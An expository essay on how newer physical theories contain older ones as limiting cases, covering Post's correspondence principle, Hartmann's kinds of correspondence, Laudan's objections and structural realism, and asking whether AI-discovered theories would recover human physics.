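# Recovering old theories as limiting cases, and whether AI-discovered theories would contain human physics

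## What it means for a new theory to contain an old one

When physicists replace a theory, the old one usually stays in use. Astronomers and engineers kept using Newton's mechanics after Einstein's relativity corrected it, because the relativistic equations become almost identical to Newton's for bodies that move much more slowly than light. Physicists call the older theory a limiting case of the newer one and say that the newer theory contains it. In *Special and General Relativity*, Einstein wrote that the best fate for a theory is to lead to a more comprehensive one in which it "lives on as a limiting case". His example was electrostatics, the study of electric charges at rest, whose laws follow from Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism when the fields do not change with time.

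It is less obvious which parts of an old theory survive in the new one. They might be only its numerical predictions, or its equations as well, or its whole account of what the world consists of. The question now also applies to computer programs that find formulas in physical data and forecast the behaviour of physical systems. If such a program arrived at a theory at least as accurate as the human one, would that theory contain human physics as relativity contains Newton's mechanics? The shape of the Earth is a simple case that illustrates both versions of the question.

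### The flat map and the sphere

In *The Relativity of Wrong*, Asimov (1989) answered a correspondent who argued that present theories were no better than past ones because every past theory had proved wrong. Asimov replied that the flat-Earth theory is wrong but nearly right, and that one can work out how nearly.

Imagine a large flat sheet that touches the Earth at the point where a surveyor stands. The surveyor moves a distance d along the sheet, and by then the ground lies some height s below it. The Earth's centre, the starting point and the surveyor's new position form a right-angled triangle. Its short sides are the Earth's radius R and the distance d, and its long side is R + s. Pythagoras' theorem gives

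(R + s)² = R² + d², and therefore 2Rs + s² = d².

Over short distances s is tiny beside R, so dropping s² costs almost nothing, and what remains is

s ≈ d² / 2R.

Asimov puts the Earth's diameter at 12,755 km across the equator and 12,711 km from pole to pole, an average of about 12,733 km. Over the first kilometre the surface drops by 1/12,733 of a kilometre, or about 8 cm. (Asimov's own figure is 8 inches over a mile.) The drop grows with the square of the distance, reaching nearly 8 m after 10 km and almost 800 m after 100 km. Hills and ditches hide a drop of 8 cm, and Asimov thinks people took so long to give up the flat Earth because the effect is so small.

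In this report, a *theory* consists of some quantities or kinds of thing (in the example, points, distances and directions), laws that relate them, and the predictions that follow from the laws. Flat geometry is the predecessor theory, S, and spherical geometry is the successor, L.

A theory's *domain of validity* is the range of conditions in which people have tested it and found it accurate. Its limits depend on how much error they will accept. A builder who needs the ground level to within a millimetre can treat the Earth as flat for about 110 m, while a hiking mapmaker who needs heights only to within 10 m can do so for about 11 km. Both figures come from the formula for s, which assumes a spherical Earth. A person who knew only flat geometry could report where it had worked so far but could not calculate where it would begin to fail. Einstein made the same point about his own work, writing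 that general relativity had shown that special relativity holds only where the influence of gravity can be disregarded.

Whether the flat map is accurate enough depends on the ratio of the distance to the radius, d/R, not on either length alone. This ratio is *dimensionless*, a length divided by a length, so it has the same value in miles as in kilometres. For a walk of one kilometre, it is about 0.00016. Batterman (2016), in *Notes to Intertheory Relations in Physics*, recommends using a dimensionless ratio in the relativistic case too, so that the choice of units cannot affect the result. There the ratio is the square of a body's speed divided by the square of the speed of light.

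A *limit* is the value that an expression approaches as some quantity in it approaches a given value, often zero. As d/R approaches zero, the formulas of spherical geometry approach those of flat geometry. Robert Batterman's older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general pattern as the newer theory tending to the older one as a small parameter ε goes to zero, and adds that some equations of the newer theory may have no counterpart in the older one. For example, the total area of a sphere, 4πR², does not involve d, and no formula for the area of an endless plane corresponds to it.

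People often describe this limit as letting the Earth's radius go to infinity. The algebra comes out the same, but the Earth's radius does not change. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, requires that a limit make physical sense, and reports a distinction drawn by the philosopher John Norton. An idealisation introduces a fictional system, such as an infinitely large Earth. An approximation describes the real system inexactly, as when a surveyor treats a town as flat. Norton holds that in cases like recovering Newton's mechanics from relativity, one can always replace the idealisation with an approximation. The same is true of the flat map.

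### Predictions, laws and concepts

The flat map's predictions still hold within a town. If two roads meet at a right angle and each runs for one kilometre, flat and spherical geometry give straight-line distances between their far ends that differ by about three thousandths of a millimetre, which is too small for any tape measure to detect.

The laws survive in a looser sense. On a plane, the sides of a right-angled triangle obey Pythagoras' theorem, c² = a² + b². On a sphere, with lengths measured along the surface, they obey

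cos(c/R) = cos(a/R) · cos(b/R),

which looks quite different. For sides much shorter than R, however, one can expand the cosines in powers of the small ratios, and the result is

c² ≈ a² + b² − a²b²/3R².

Pythagoras' theorem has reappeared, with a correction that shrinks much faster than the other terms as the triangle gets smaller. When the two shorter sides are 100 km long, the theorem overstates the longest side by about 3 m. It fails altogether for a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around the globe from each other. All three sides are about 10,000 km long, but the theorem predicts 14,142 km for one of them.

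Strictly, then, the flat law is false for every triangle on the sphere, however small, and spherical geometry yields only an approximation to it. This is normal in physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Galileo's law of falling bodies, in which acceleration near the ground is constant. In Newton's theory, it varies with distance from the Earth's centre. The two contradict each other, so Newton's theory yields only a close approximation to Galileo's law.

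A theory can match an older theory's numbers without recovering its laws. A long table of surveyed distances would agree with the flat map at every entry without containing Pythagoras' theorem. In 1956 the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a similarly undemanding test, in which a newer theory absorbs an older one if it explains the same observations more systematically. As the encyclopedia reports, critics found the test too weak, because without a link between the structures of the two theories, nobody can use the newer one to explain why the older one worked or to justify relying on it further. The sphere does provide that link, since a surveyor can use its correction term to work out when Pythagoras' theorem is accurate enough.

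Some old concepts do not survive in the new theory. On a flat Earth, "down" is one direction, the same for everybody, and all plumb lines are parallel. On a sphere, down means towards the centre, so each place has its own. Two plumb lines a kilometre apart differ by about a hundredth of a degree, too little for a builder to notice, so the numbers still agree across a town. But spherical geometry contains no single direction for those plumb lines to approximate, and on opposite sides of the globe "down" points opposite ways. We still use the word, but it no longer refers to one direction shared by everybody. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, a review of work on how successive theories are related, calls this carry-over of vocabulary "term correspondence" and notes that the meaning of a term can change.

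Asimov's argument looks weaker at this level. He measures how wrong a theory is by the size of the correction it needs, and the corrections to the shape of the Earth got steadily smaller. The flat Earth became a sphere, then a sphere flattened at the poles by a third of one per cent, then a slight pear shape that a satellite detected in 1958. He concludes that theories are incomplete more than they are wrong, which holds up well for the numbers. But the size of a numerical correction gives little idea of how much the picture has changed. Asimov himself observes that a flat Earth must either go on for ever or have an edge, while a round one is finite and has no edge, and the correction from flat to round was only 8 cm in a kilometre.

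Some concepts last better than "down" did. Asimov points out that the Greeks introduced latitude and longitude and drew reasonable maps of the Mediterranean without allowing for the Earth's roundness, and that mapmakers still use latitude and longitude. We have to find out case by case which concepts last.

In physics, a new theory can agree with an old one at the level of numbers but not at the level of concepts. Hartmann cites the spectrum of hydrogen, the set of colours that the gas emits. Niels Bohr calculated it in 1913 from a model in which electrons circle the nucleus on a few permitted orbits, and quantum mechanics later gave the same values, to a good approximation, from very different assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle*, the philosopher Hans Radder found that Bohr's own thinking moved between numerical, conceptual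 and formal agreement with classical physics. The same entry describes Heinz Post's general correspondence principle, which holds that any acceptable new theory must turn into its predecessor wherever tests had confirmed the predecessor well. Whether that principle is true depends on which level of agreement is meant.

### Three things people call an AI theory

Human physics would be like the flat map if a machine found a better theory. Its predictions would have to survive wherever both theories match the measurements. If each theory matches a set of measurements to within some margin of error, the two cannot differ on those measurements by more than twice that margin. Physicists take this for granted. Joseph Ford and Giorgio Mantica, whom the entry on Bohr quotes, require any two valid theories to agree, to the relevant accuracy, wherever their domains of validity overlap. But the argument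 applies only to those measurements, and it gives no reason to expect the same equations or quantities in both theories. Whether they would share those depends largely on what sort of machine theory one has in mind.

Some AI-discovered theories are equations found by *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of data. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in physics, traces the method from an early program called BACON to AI Feynman, which recovered equations from the textbook *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Given the three sides of many right-angled triangles in one town, such a program should return Pythagoras' theorem, since no simpler formula fits. It might find the spherical law instead if the triangles came from across the globe and it were allowed to use cosines. Anyone can read the resulting formula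 and compare it with the human law. But the program got the concept of side length from people, because whoever prepared the data had already chosen to record side lengths.

A neural network that only predicts is a large collection of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the network's outputs match known examples. Shalyt and colleagues give the examples of GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They compare such systems with ancient astronomical devices that predicted eclipses without any theory of gravity. A network trained on surveyed distances could give the distance between any two houses in the town without containing a written version of Pythagoras's theorem. Something equivalent might still be present in its internal numbers, but a researcher would have to look for it. Good predictions would not show that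 it was there, since a system can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Shalyt and colleagues recall that Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham gave successful accounts of how light bends while holding mistaken views about how vision works. In some other networks, the human law is present because engineers build known equations into the training.

The remaining sort is a theory written by a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of human text. Shalyt and colleagues credit such models with formulas for scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the likely outcomes of particle collisions. If asked about the town, a language model would probably produce Pythagoras' theorem, the spherical correction and the right notion of "down" together, and so agree with human geometry at all three levels. Because its training texts include many geometry books, this agreement is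 poor evidence that a discoverer with no human teachers would have arrived at the same ideas. A departure from human concepts would be more informative, but Shalyt and colleagues think current training discourages it by steering models towards the consensus of a field. In July 2026 they knew of no AI system that had successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework into physics.

Some real systems combine more than one type. Shalyt and colleagues note that language models now assist programs that search for equations. When a model trained on physics textbooks helps find a formula that fits the data, we cannot tell from the formula alone how much of its form came from the measurements and how much from the textbooks.

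## Post's general correspondence principle and the objections to it

Post's principle takes its name from a narrower idea that Niels Bohr used while physicists were still working out quantum theory. Bohr numbered the permitted orbits of his 1913 atom n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the electron jumps from one orbit to another, the atom emits light of a single frequency, equal to the difference in energy between the two orbits divided by Planck's constant. In classical electrodynamics, the older theory of charges and radiation, a circling charge by contrast radiates all the time, both at the frequency of its orbit and at whole-number multiples of that frequency, called harmonics.

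The two accounts differ greatly for small orbits and hardly at all for large ones. When the electron in a hydrogen atom jumps from orbit 2 to orbit 1, Bohr's formula gives light at three times the frequency at which the electron had been circling. The light's frequency is about 17 per cent higher than the electron's for a jump from orbit 10 to orbit 9, and about 1.5 per cent higher for a jump from orbit 100 to orbit 99. Bohr found a similar agreement for brightness. In large orbits, the probability of a jump is proportional to the square of the amplitude of the corresponding harmonic in the classical motion. Another of his rules, which applies to orbits of any size, is that an electron can jump a given number of steps only if its classical motion contains the harmonic of that number. If the motion contains only the first and third harmonics, an electron in orbit 100 can reach orbit 99 or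 97 but not 98.

Scholars disagree about which of these relations Bohr meant by "the correspondence principle". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do agree that he did not mean a general requirement that quantum mechanics reproduce classical predictions. When his colleague Léon Rosenfeld suggested that reading, Bohr protested that such a requirement "is not at all a principle" because it is obvious. Many physicists nevertheless use the term that way. In his 1933 textbook, Max Born defined the principle as the demand that quantum mechanics turn into classical mechanics for large masses and large orbits. The philosopher Heinz Post modelled his own principle on Bohr's, but it is much closer to Born's version.

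### What Post claimed

Post founded a school of philosophy of science at Chelsea College in London. French and Kamminga (1993) reprinted his 1971 paper in *Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics*, with fifteen essays by former students and other philosophers. Paul Feyerabend, who opposed the picture of science as steady accumulation, called the paper "brilliant" and a partial antidote to his own view.

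Post wanted philosophers to study how scientists construct theories, and he drew several strategies from the physics and chemistry of the previous 300 years. The most important, he thought, was the general correspondence principle: L has to explain why S succeeded, and it does so by "degenerating" into S wherever S had stood up well to testing. Hartmann gives the refined version as a formula:

S\* = T(L|Q).

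S\* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory. L|Q is the new theory L, restricted by a condition Q to roughly the range of the old one. T is a translation from the vocabulary of L into that of S. For the flat map, S\* is plane geometry as surveyors use it in towns, and Q is the condition that distances are tiny compared with the Earth's radius. T translates "shortest path along the surface" as "straight line" and "towards the Earth's centre" as "down". Spherical geometry, restricted and translated in this way, gives plane geometry with errors too small to measure, so the equals sign has to mean "equal to a good approximation".

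Each symbol in the formula raises a difficulty. The translation may be far more complicated than a word-for-word dictionary. The extent of S\*, the successful part of S, is a guess at any given time, because nobody knows how the old theory would do in tests that nobody has yet made. Post also conceded that S\* may look smaller from the standpoint of L than it did from the standpoint of S. This is a large concession, because if supporters of the new theory may decide afterwards what the old one got right, they can shrink S\* until the formula holds.

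Post used the formula against Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued that revolutions bring losses as well as gains. In a *Kuhn-loss*, scientists still recognise a phenomenon as real but can no longer explain it. Post denied that such losses happen. He claimed that everything well confirmed in the old theory is also well confirmed in the new one. In symbols, S\*\* = S\*, where S\* and L\* are the well-confirmed parts of the old and new theories and S\*\* is their overlap. He thought the record of the last 300 years supported this, with one exception.

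One of Post's favourite cases was the periodic table. Chemists arranged the elements in rows and columns by their chemical behaviour before anyone knew what atoms consist of. Quantum mechanics later changed the account of what an atom is and explained the arrangement without altering it. Post expected the arrangement to survive any future revolution in fundamental physics too. More generally, he held that the lower levels of a theory, which lie close to the observations, are stable, while the higher and less well-confirmed levels change.

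Post meant the principle to guide scientists as well as to describe what they had done. He wrote that a new theory that fails it belongs in the "wastepaper basket". The philosopher Michael Shaffer has since divided the principle into two simpler claims. One, continuity, is that the succession of theories in a field has no gaps. The other, conservatism, is that each successor changes its predecessor only as much as needed to remove its empirical faults. Conservatism is much bolder than continuity, since a theory can recover all of its predecessor's successes and still revise it more than the evidence required.

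Post said he had found only one counterexample to his principle, quantum mechanics. He argued that it cannot be reduced to classical mechanics, despite what some textbooks imply. He kept the principle and concluded from this failure that quantum mechanics was incomplete and did not yet qualify as a successor to classical mechanics.

Hartmann describes the difficulty as a conflict among three beliefs: that Post's principle describes history correctly, that we are justified in believing quantum mechanics, and that quantum and classical mechanics deal with some of the same phenomena. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects the third. She holds that physicists can model some things with quantum mechanics and others with classical mechanics, and that no quantum model of the classical phenomena exists. Most physicists assume that quantum mechanics covers billiard balls in principle and that only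 the length of the calculation prevents them from showing it. Hans Radder thinks the principle applies to the quantum case, because he accepts looser links between the theories than Post did.

Whoever is right about that, the episode is strong evidence against discarding every theory that fails Post's test. If physicists in the late 1920s had applied the test as strictly as Post did, they would have thrown out what became the best-tested theory in physics. A principle may describe most successful theories quite well and still be a dangerous rule for rejecting new ones.

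### Seven kinds of correspondence

After reviewing the case studies in the volume honoring Post, Hartmann concluded that no single relation links every theory to its successor. He listed seven possible relations, several of which can hold at once. He considered only which parts of the theoretical apparatus carry over, not whether the things the old theory describes still exist according to the new one.

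*Term correspondence*, the least demanding kind, is the carry-over of vocabulary, as in the earlier example of "down" on the round Earth. "Mass" passed from Newton's mechanics to relativity in the same way. In *numerical correspondence*, the theories agree on the values of some quantities, as Bohr's model and quantum mechanics do on the spectrum of hydrogen. In *observational correspondence*, they agree on what people would see under stated conditions. The philosopher Arthur Fine's example is David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions. Einstein complained that it could not recover the ordinary account of a ball bouncing back and forth between two walls. Fine agreed, but pointed out that it does recover what an observer would expect to see when looking at the ball. The two theories therefore agree about every measurement but disagree about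 what the ball does while nobody is measuring it.

Post probably had *law correspondence* in mind, in which an equation of the old theory reappears in the new one, usually as an approximation. For example, the relativistic formula for kinetic energy reduces to Newton's ½mv² plus corrections that are negligible at low speeds. If two theories share a law in this sense, they also share the numerical predictions that follow from it, and physicists can use the new theory to explain why the old one worked.

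*Initial or boundary condition correspondence* is a looser link, in which a result of one theory becomes a starting assumption of the next. Harmke Kamminga found it in the history of theories about the origin of life. A new theory might start from an earlier conclusion about the gases in the early atmosphere, and researchers would then look for chemical laws that could produce living things from those gases. The earlier conclusion narrows down the possible laws, but the new theory does not explain it.

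In *model correspondence*, a simplified system from the old theory reappears in the new one. The usual example is the harmonic oscillator, an idealised weight on a spring, which appears in classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and quantum field theory. Sometimes a feature of a model acquires a new physical meaning, and Post remarked that scientists in such cases had built better than they knew. For example, crystallographers described crystals as regular lattices of units a century before physicists identified the units with atoms.

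The last kind, *structure correspondence*, relates the mathematical frameworks of two theories. Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, one of the essays for Post, compares the rules by which Newtonian and relativistic physicists convert measurements between observers in steady relative motion. Each set of rules forms a mathematical group, so applying two rules in succession gives another rule in the set. Both groups contain the ordinary rotations and shifts of three-dimensional space, and both theories associate momentum with shifts in space and energy with shifts in time. Both groups can be derived together by slightly changing Einstein's reasoning. The derivation leaves one number undetermined, a speed that is the same for every observer. An infinite speed gives Newton's rules, and a finite one gives Einstein's.

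Post hoped his principle would help scientists construct theories, but the list is rather discouraging. As Hartmann notes, physicists can check for numerical or observational agreement only after they have a finished theory, and the same is often true of agreement in laws. Models and structures are more helpful in constructing a theory. But a shared structure does not guarantee the same numbers, because it may be too far removed from anything measurable. Physicists who keep the old structure therefore still have to show that they can recover the old successes.

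### Equations and explanations without a counterpart

Radder (1991), in *Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle*, argued that Post's principle needs to be qualified and its scope limited. One of his examples is the relativistic equation E = m₀c², which gives the energy of a body at rest, where m₀ is its mass when it is not moving. The equation does not contain the body's speed, so it stays the same in the limit where that speed is small compared with that of light, yet nothing in Newton's mechanics corresponds to it.

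Radder's example shows that Post's formula cannot be an equality, so the new theory does not simply reduce to the old one. Relativity restricted to low speeds contains Newton's confirmed results, but it also assigns each body a constant energy. Only changes in energy matter in Newton's mechanics, so this extra energy has no effect as long as the masses stay the same. The example therefore does not show that anything was lost in the transition, and it is compatible with Post's denial of Kuhn-losses.

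A Kuhn-loss is a better test of that denial, and Kuhn's best-known case comes from chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists held that metals contained a substance called phlogiston, which escaped when the metal burned or rusted, and that an ore became a metal by absorbing phlogiston from burning charcoal. The theory could therefore explain why metals resemble one another in being shiny and easy to bend, when their ores look so different. In Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory, metals were instead elements, and many ores were compounds of metals with oxygen. His theory accounted much better for weights, since metals get heavier when they rust, but it gave no reason why metals should be alike. Physicists explained the resemblance only in the twentieth century, by electrons that move freely through the metal.

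Post could reply that nobody had confirmed the phlogiston account of shininess by any independent test, so it never belonged to S\*. This is fair, but it limits his thesis to tested results and leaves out explanations. Chemists who valued the old explanation would have counted its disappearance as a loss. Hartmann calls this view the loser's perspective, a phrase he borrows from Paul Hoyningen-Huene's study of Kuhn.

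Defenders of Newton sometimes argue that relativity never contradicted him, since the evidence for his laws came only from slow bodies and he should have limited his claims to them. Kuhn replied that the same argument would rescue phlogiston theory, because any theory is safe if it claims only what its supporters had already observed. Saunders, who defends Post on most points, agrees with Kuhn here. He writes that a theory restricted to the experiments already performed becomes a catalogue of observations, so recovering the old equations in some range does not by itself show that science accumulates knowledge.

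### Laudan's list and Saunders's reply

The best-known attack on the idea that theories contain their predecessors is by Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. His target was convergent realism, the view that science succeeds because its theories are approximately true and that successive theories approach the truth while preserving suitable parts of what came before. Realists had claimed that new theories typically contain old ones as limiting cases. Laudan called this "patently false" and listed examples:

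- Copernicus's astronomy dropped the equant, a device of Ptolemy's that made planets move at an uneven pace.
- Newton's physics kept few of Descartes's laws.
- Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity did not contain that of his predecessor, Jean-Antoine Nollet.
- Relativity discarded the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves.
- The wave theory of light discarded the mechanisms of the particle theory.
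- Modern genetics does not yield Darwin's pangenesis, the idea that every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive cells.

Laudan also doubted that scientists try to preserve old theories. To his knowledge, nobody had criticised the wave theory of light for failing to keep the mechanisms of the particle theory. He thought that if scientists follow any general strategy, it is to accept a successful theory whether or not it contains the laws and mechanisms of the previous one.

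Much of Laudan's argument depends on his strict definition of a limiting case. He counts an old theory as a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory assigns a value to every quantity in the old one, and the values are the same or nearly so under suitable conditions. Everything in the old theory's world must therefore also exist in the new theory's world. Nineteenth-century physicists wrote about the density and compressibility of the ether. Relativity has no ether, so it gives no value for its density, not even an approximate one. Some laws of classical physics are limiting cases of relativistic laws, but by this definition classical physics as a whole is not a limiting case of relativistic physics.

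Post's formula requires much less. It covers only the well-confirmed part of the old theory, and it allows translation. It therefore does not cover the density of the ether, which nobody had measured. Most of Laudan's examples are similar. They are abandoned mechanisms or entities, which show that concepts often fail to survive but leave open whether confirmed results do. He also said that confirmed predictions sometimes disappear, but he gave few details and referred readers to his earlier work. One of his shorter examples even favours Post. Classical physicists believed that the laws of nature would look the same in a mirror, and Laudan counts it as a failure that modern field theory does not reproduce this belief. Experiments had shown that the belief is false for the weak nuclear force, which classical physicists did not know about, but it still holds for gravity and electromagnetism,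 where they had tested it.

In reply, Saunders defends Post only for theories of dynamics (his term for the mathematical theories of motion, forces and fields) that had reached a consistent, systematic form with plenty of quantitative support. Of Laudan's examples from physics, this leaves the changes from Ptolemy to Copernicus and from ether theories to relativity, and the relation between thermodynamics and statistical mechanics. Saunders discusses the first two and covers the third in a note, where he points out that physicists are still actively working on statistical mechanics.

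In Ptolemy's astronomy, a planet moves round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle. With the plane of the motion treated as the plane of complex numbers, the planet's position at time t is

z(t) = c₁ exp(iω₁t) + c₂ exp(iω₂t).

Each term describes a point going round a circle, where the size of c is the radius and ω is the rate of turning. Each added epicycle adds another term. This is a primitive form of Fourier analysis, which breaks a complicated motion into a sum of regular ones, and Bohr's harmonics are terms of the same kind. Saunders therefore regards the epicycle as a discovery that Copernicus kept and that became a permanent part of physics. The belief that the Earth stands still at the centre disappeared, along with the equant. Copernicus was glad to be rid of the equant because he thought heavenly bodies should move in circles at a constant rate.

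The continuity is weak evidence that Ptolemy was right about the planets. A sum of enough circular motions can reproduce almost any repeating path, so the method would have survived however the planets moved. There is a stronger case that the equant, which Copernicus discarded, captured something about them. Kepler later showed that planets move in ellipses, with the Sun at one of two points inside the ellipse called foci. If the ellipse is nearly circular, a planet seen from the other, empty focus turns at an almost constant rate, so that focus plays nearly the same role as Ptolemy's equant. An astronomer who compared only Ptolemy with Copernicus would have counted the equant as a loss, but a version of it returned two generations later.

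Saunders argues that when physicists abandoned the ether, they kept a mathematical framework, the mechanics of continuous media, and gave up one of its applications, to light in empty space. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz treated the ether like any other electrically insulating material, and almost everything that European physicists did with the idea carries over to the study of electricity in ordinary materials. Physicists lost no confirmed results by giving up the application to light, because nobody had ever built a satisfactory mechanical model of light from the ether. Saunders admits that if such a model had existed, its loss would have been a serious case for Laudan.

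Hartmann objects that Saunders tends to dismiss whatever fails to carry over as insignificant, including entities and sometimes laws, and so protects the thesis from counterexamples. The restriction to dynamics also leaves a much smaller claim than Post's, which covered chemistry too. The smaller claim is easier to defend, but for a reason that has little to do with truth, since physicists can most easily reuse the parts of mature mathematical theories. Still, Saunders's request for detail seems reasonable. A list of abandoned mechanisms does not settle the matter until someone says which confirmed result each one supported and whether the later theory recovers it.

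### Fresnel, Maxwell and structural realism

In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall gave an example in which the equations survived and the mechanism did not. Augustin Fresnel had worked out in the 1820s how much light a surface such as glass reflects and how much it lets through. He thought of light as a vibration in an elastic solid ether. For light vibrating at right angles to the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays, his result for the size of the reflected vibration, compared with the incoming one, is

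reflected / incoming = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r),

leaving out a minus sign. Here i is the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. Light arriving at 45° on ordinary glass continues at about 28°. The ratio is then about 0.30, and since the energy goes with the square of the vibration, the glass reflects about 9 per cent of it.

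James Clerk Maxwell's theory, in which light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields, gives the same formula. Physicists now take Fresnel's "vibration" to be the strength of the electric field, not the movement of anything solid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Worrall thought that the form of the relations had carried over along with the successful predictions, but that the whole theory with its mechanisms had not. He proposed *structural realism*, the view that successful theories get the structure of the world approximately right but may be quite wrong about the things that have that structure. He hoped this would accommodate both Laudan's examples and the argument, associated with Hilary Putnam, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories captured nothing about reality.

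Fresnel's equations are an unusually clean example because they passed into Maxwell's theory without change. Most old laws hold only approximately in the new theory, as Pythagoras' theorem does on a sphere. Hartmann thought that the case studies did not supply enough evidence for structural realism in general. Another doubt, which Stemeroff (2022) takes from the philosopher Stathis Psillos, is that keeping structure may be only "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Physicists may reuse equations because they know how to handle them.

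Other realists have tried to save more than structure. *In defense of convergent realism (1982)* argued that a theory could be approximately true even if its central terms, such as "ether", do not refer to anything. Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, examined the popular strategy of dividing a false theory into its working parts, which produced its successes, and the rest. The realist then has to show only that the working parts were approximately true. This strategy fits Fresnel's theory well, since the solid ether does not appear in his formula. But philosophers may identify the working parts by looking at which ones survived, and then those parts survive by definition. Vickers therefore considered a recipe for identifying at least some of them in advance.

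### When it is unclear which theory to recover

Unlike these cases, one that Hartmann describes has no obvious predecessor. A superconductor is a material that conducts electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Since 1957 physicists have explained the ordinary kind with the BCS theory, named after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, in which electrons move through the material in pairs. In the 1980s experimenters found materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and the theory did not seem to cover them.

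When Hartmann wrote in 2002, theorists had worked on high-temperature superconductivity for almost fifteen years without agreeing on even a general strategy. Some wanted to stay as close to the BCS theory as possible, hoping to treat all superconductors together. Others proposed models that do not reduce to the BCS theory in any limit. Post's rule would give grounds for rejecting these models only if they were meant to replace the BCS theory. Their defenders could answer that the new materials are a separate subject and that the BCS theory can still describe the old ones. Physicists have to find out by research whether two phenomena are similar enough to need one theory, and until they do, they cannot tell which theories Post's rule applies to.

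Physicists can also insist on too much unity. In another essay for Post, Allan Franklin describes the "fifth force", a proposed change to Newton's law of gravitation. Theorists arrived at it partly by trying to explain why certain subatomic particles violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. The modified law became Newton's in the appropriate limit, so it passed Post's test. Experimenters then looked for the force and did not find it. Recovering Newton's law made the proposal worth testing but did not guarantee that it was true.

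### Why so much survives

Neither side denies that much of physics lasts. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whom Hartmann quotes, expected Maxwell's equations and the second law of thermodynamics to stay for good, and thought that philosophers now had to understand stability rather than revolutions. Part of this stability is easy to explain, because two theories that match the same measurements must make nearly the same predictions for them. But this doesn't explain why physicists also keep so many laws, models and mathematical structures when other theories might match the measurements equally well.

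Post answered that scientific theory "converges towards a unique truth". If the old laws were roughly right about the world, any better theory will include something like them. Making this precise requires a measure of how far a theory is from the truth, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone has found one. The physicist and philosopher Michael Redhead raised the possibility that there is no final theory to approach, only an endless series of nested levels of structure. The entities that Laudan listed also came and went without any obvious trend.

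Physicists may also keep parts of old theories because starting again takes too much work. On this view, young physicists learn the methods of a tradition and advance by extending it, and anyone who discarded the existing mathematics would publish too little to keep a job. Hartmann grants that this may be partly true, and it would account for the special stability of mathematical structure, on which so much else depends. But although it explains why physicists try old tools first, it does not explain why those tools so often work on problems they weren't designed for. Einstein took from Newton's mechanics the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, applied it to light, and correctly predicted how fast particles behave before anyone had measured it. The wish to save effort does not explain why those predictions were correct. However, successes like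 this one are easier to remember than failures, and the many failed attempts to explain light by an elastic ether also reused old mechanics.

Hartmann prefers an explanation based on coherence, meaning how well a set of beliefs fits together. A new theory linked to a largely successful old one inherits some of its support, so adopting it leaves scientists with a better-connected set of beliefs than an unconnected rival would. This explanation also allows for revolutions, because sometimes only a sharp break can restore coherence. Hartmann and Luc Bovens had built a probabilistic measure of coherence, but Hartmann had not yet used it to show that correspondence raises the coherence of scientists' beliefs, and he offered this only as a plausible hypothesis. He also quotes the philosopher Peter Kosso's objection that beliefs can fit together well without being anchored to reality.

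The three explanations have different implications for physicists with a different history. If theories converge on one truth, such physicists should eventually arrive at our laws, or something we could translate into them. If the main cause is the effort of starting again, they might match all our measurements with mathematics we would not recognise, because they would have been preserving different habits. Coherence is compatible with either outcome, since a body of beliefs can grow coherently from more than one starting point.

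## How Newtonian mechanics is recovered from relativity

Relativity is the usual example of a theory that contains an older one, in this case Newtonian mechanics. A single Newtonian formula can be recovered from relativity in a few lines of algebra, but recovering Newton's whole account of space, time and gravity requires further assumptions, and physicists who choose different assumptions arrive at different theories.

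### Kinetic energy and an infinite speed of light

In special relativity, a body of mass m moving at speed v has the kinetic energy

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. The factor γ equals 1 for a body at rest and grows without bound as the body approaches the speed of light. Expanding it in powers of v²/c² gives

(γ − 1)mc² = ½mv² (1 + ¾v²/c² + ⅝v⁴/c⁴ + …).

Newton's formula for kinetic energy is the first term when the relativistic formula is expanded in powers of speed. For a 300-tonne airliner flying at 250 m/s, Newton's formula gives about 9.4 billion joules. The next term adds about 5 parts in ten trillion, or 0.005 joules, which is enough to lift a one-gram paper clip by half a metre. At a tenth of the speed of light, the relativistic energy exceeds Newton's by 0.76 per cent, and at half the speed of light by 24 per cent.

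The error also depends on the quantity being calculated. Relativistic momentum is γmv, which at a tenth of the speed of light exceeds Newton's mv by 0.50 per cent. Someone who can tolerate an error of 0.6 per cent can therefore use Newton's formula for the momentum of a particle at that speed, but not for its kinetic energy.

Textbooks often describe this recovery as letting c go to infinity. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, quotes the physicist Lev Landau as writing that one can make the transition "formally" this way. A body's total energy, γmc², includes the rest energy mc², which grows without bound as c does, so physicists have to subtract it before taking the limit. Whether the m in the recovered formula still means what Newton meant by mass is a separate dispute.

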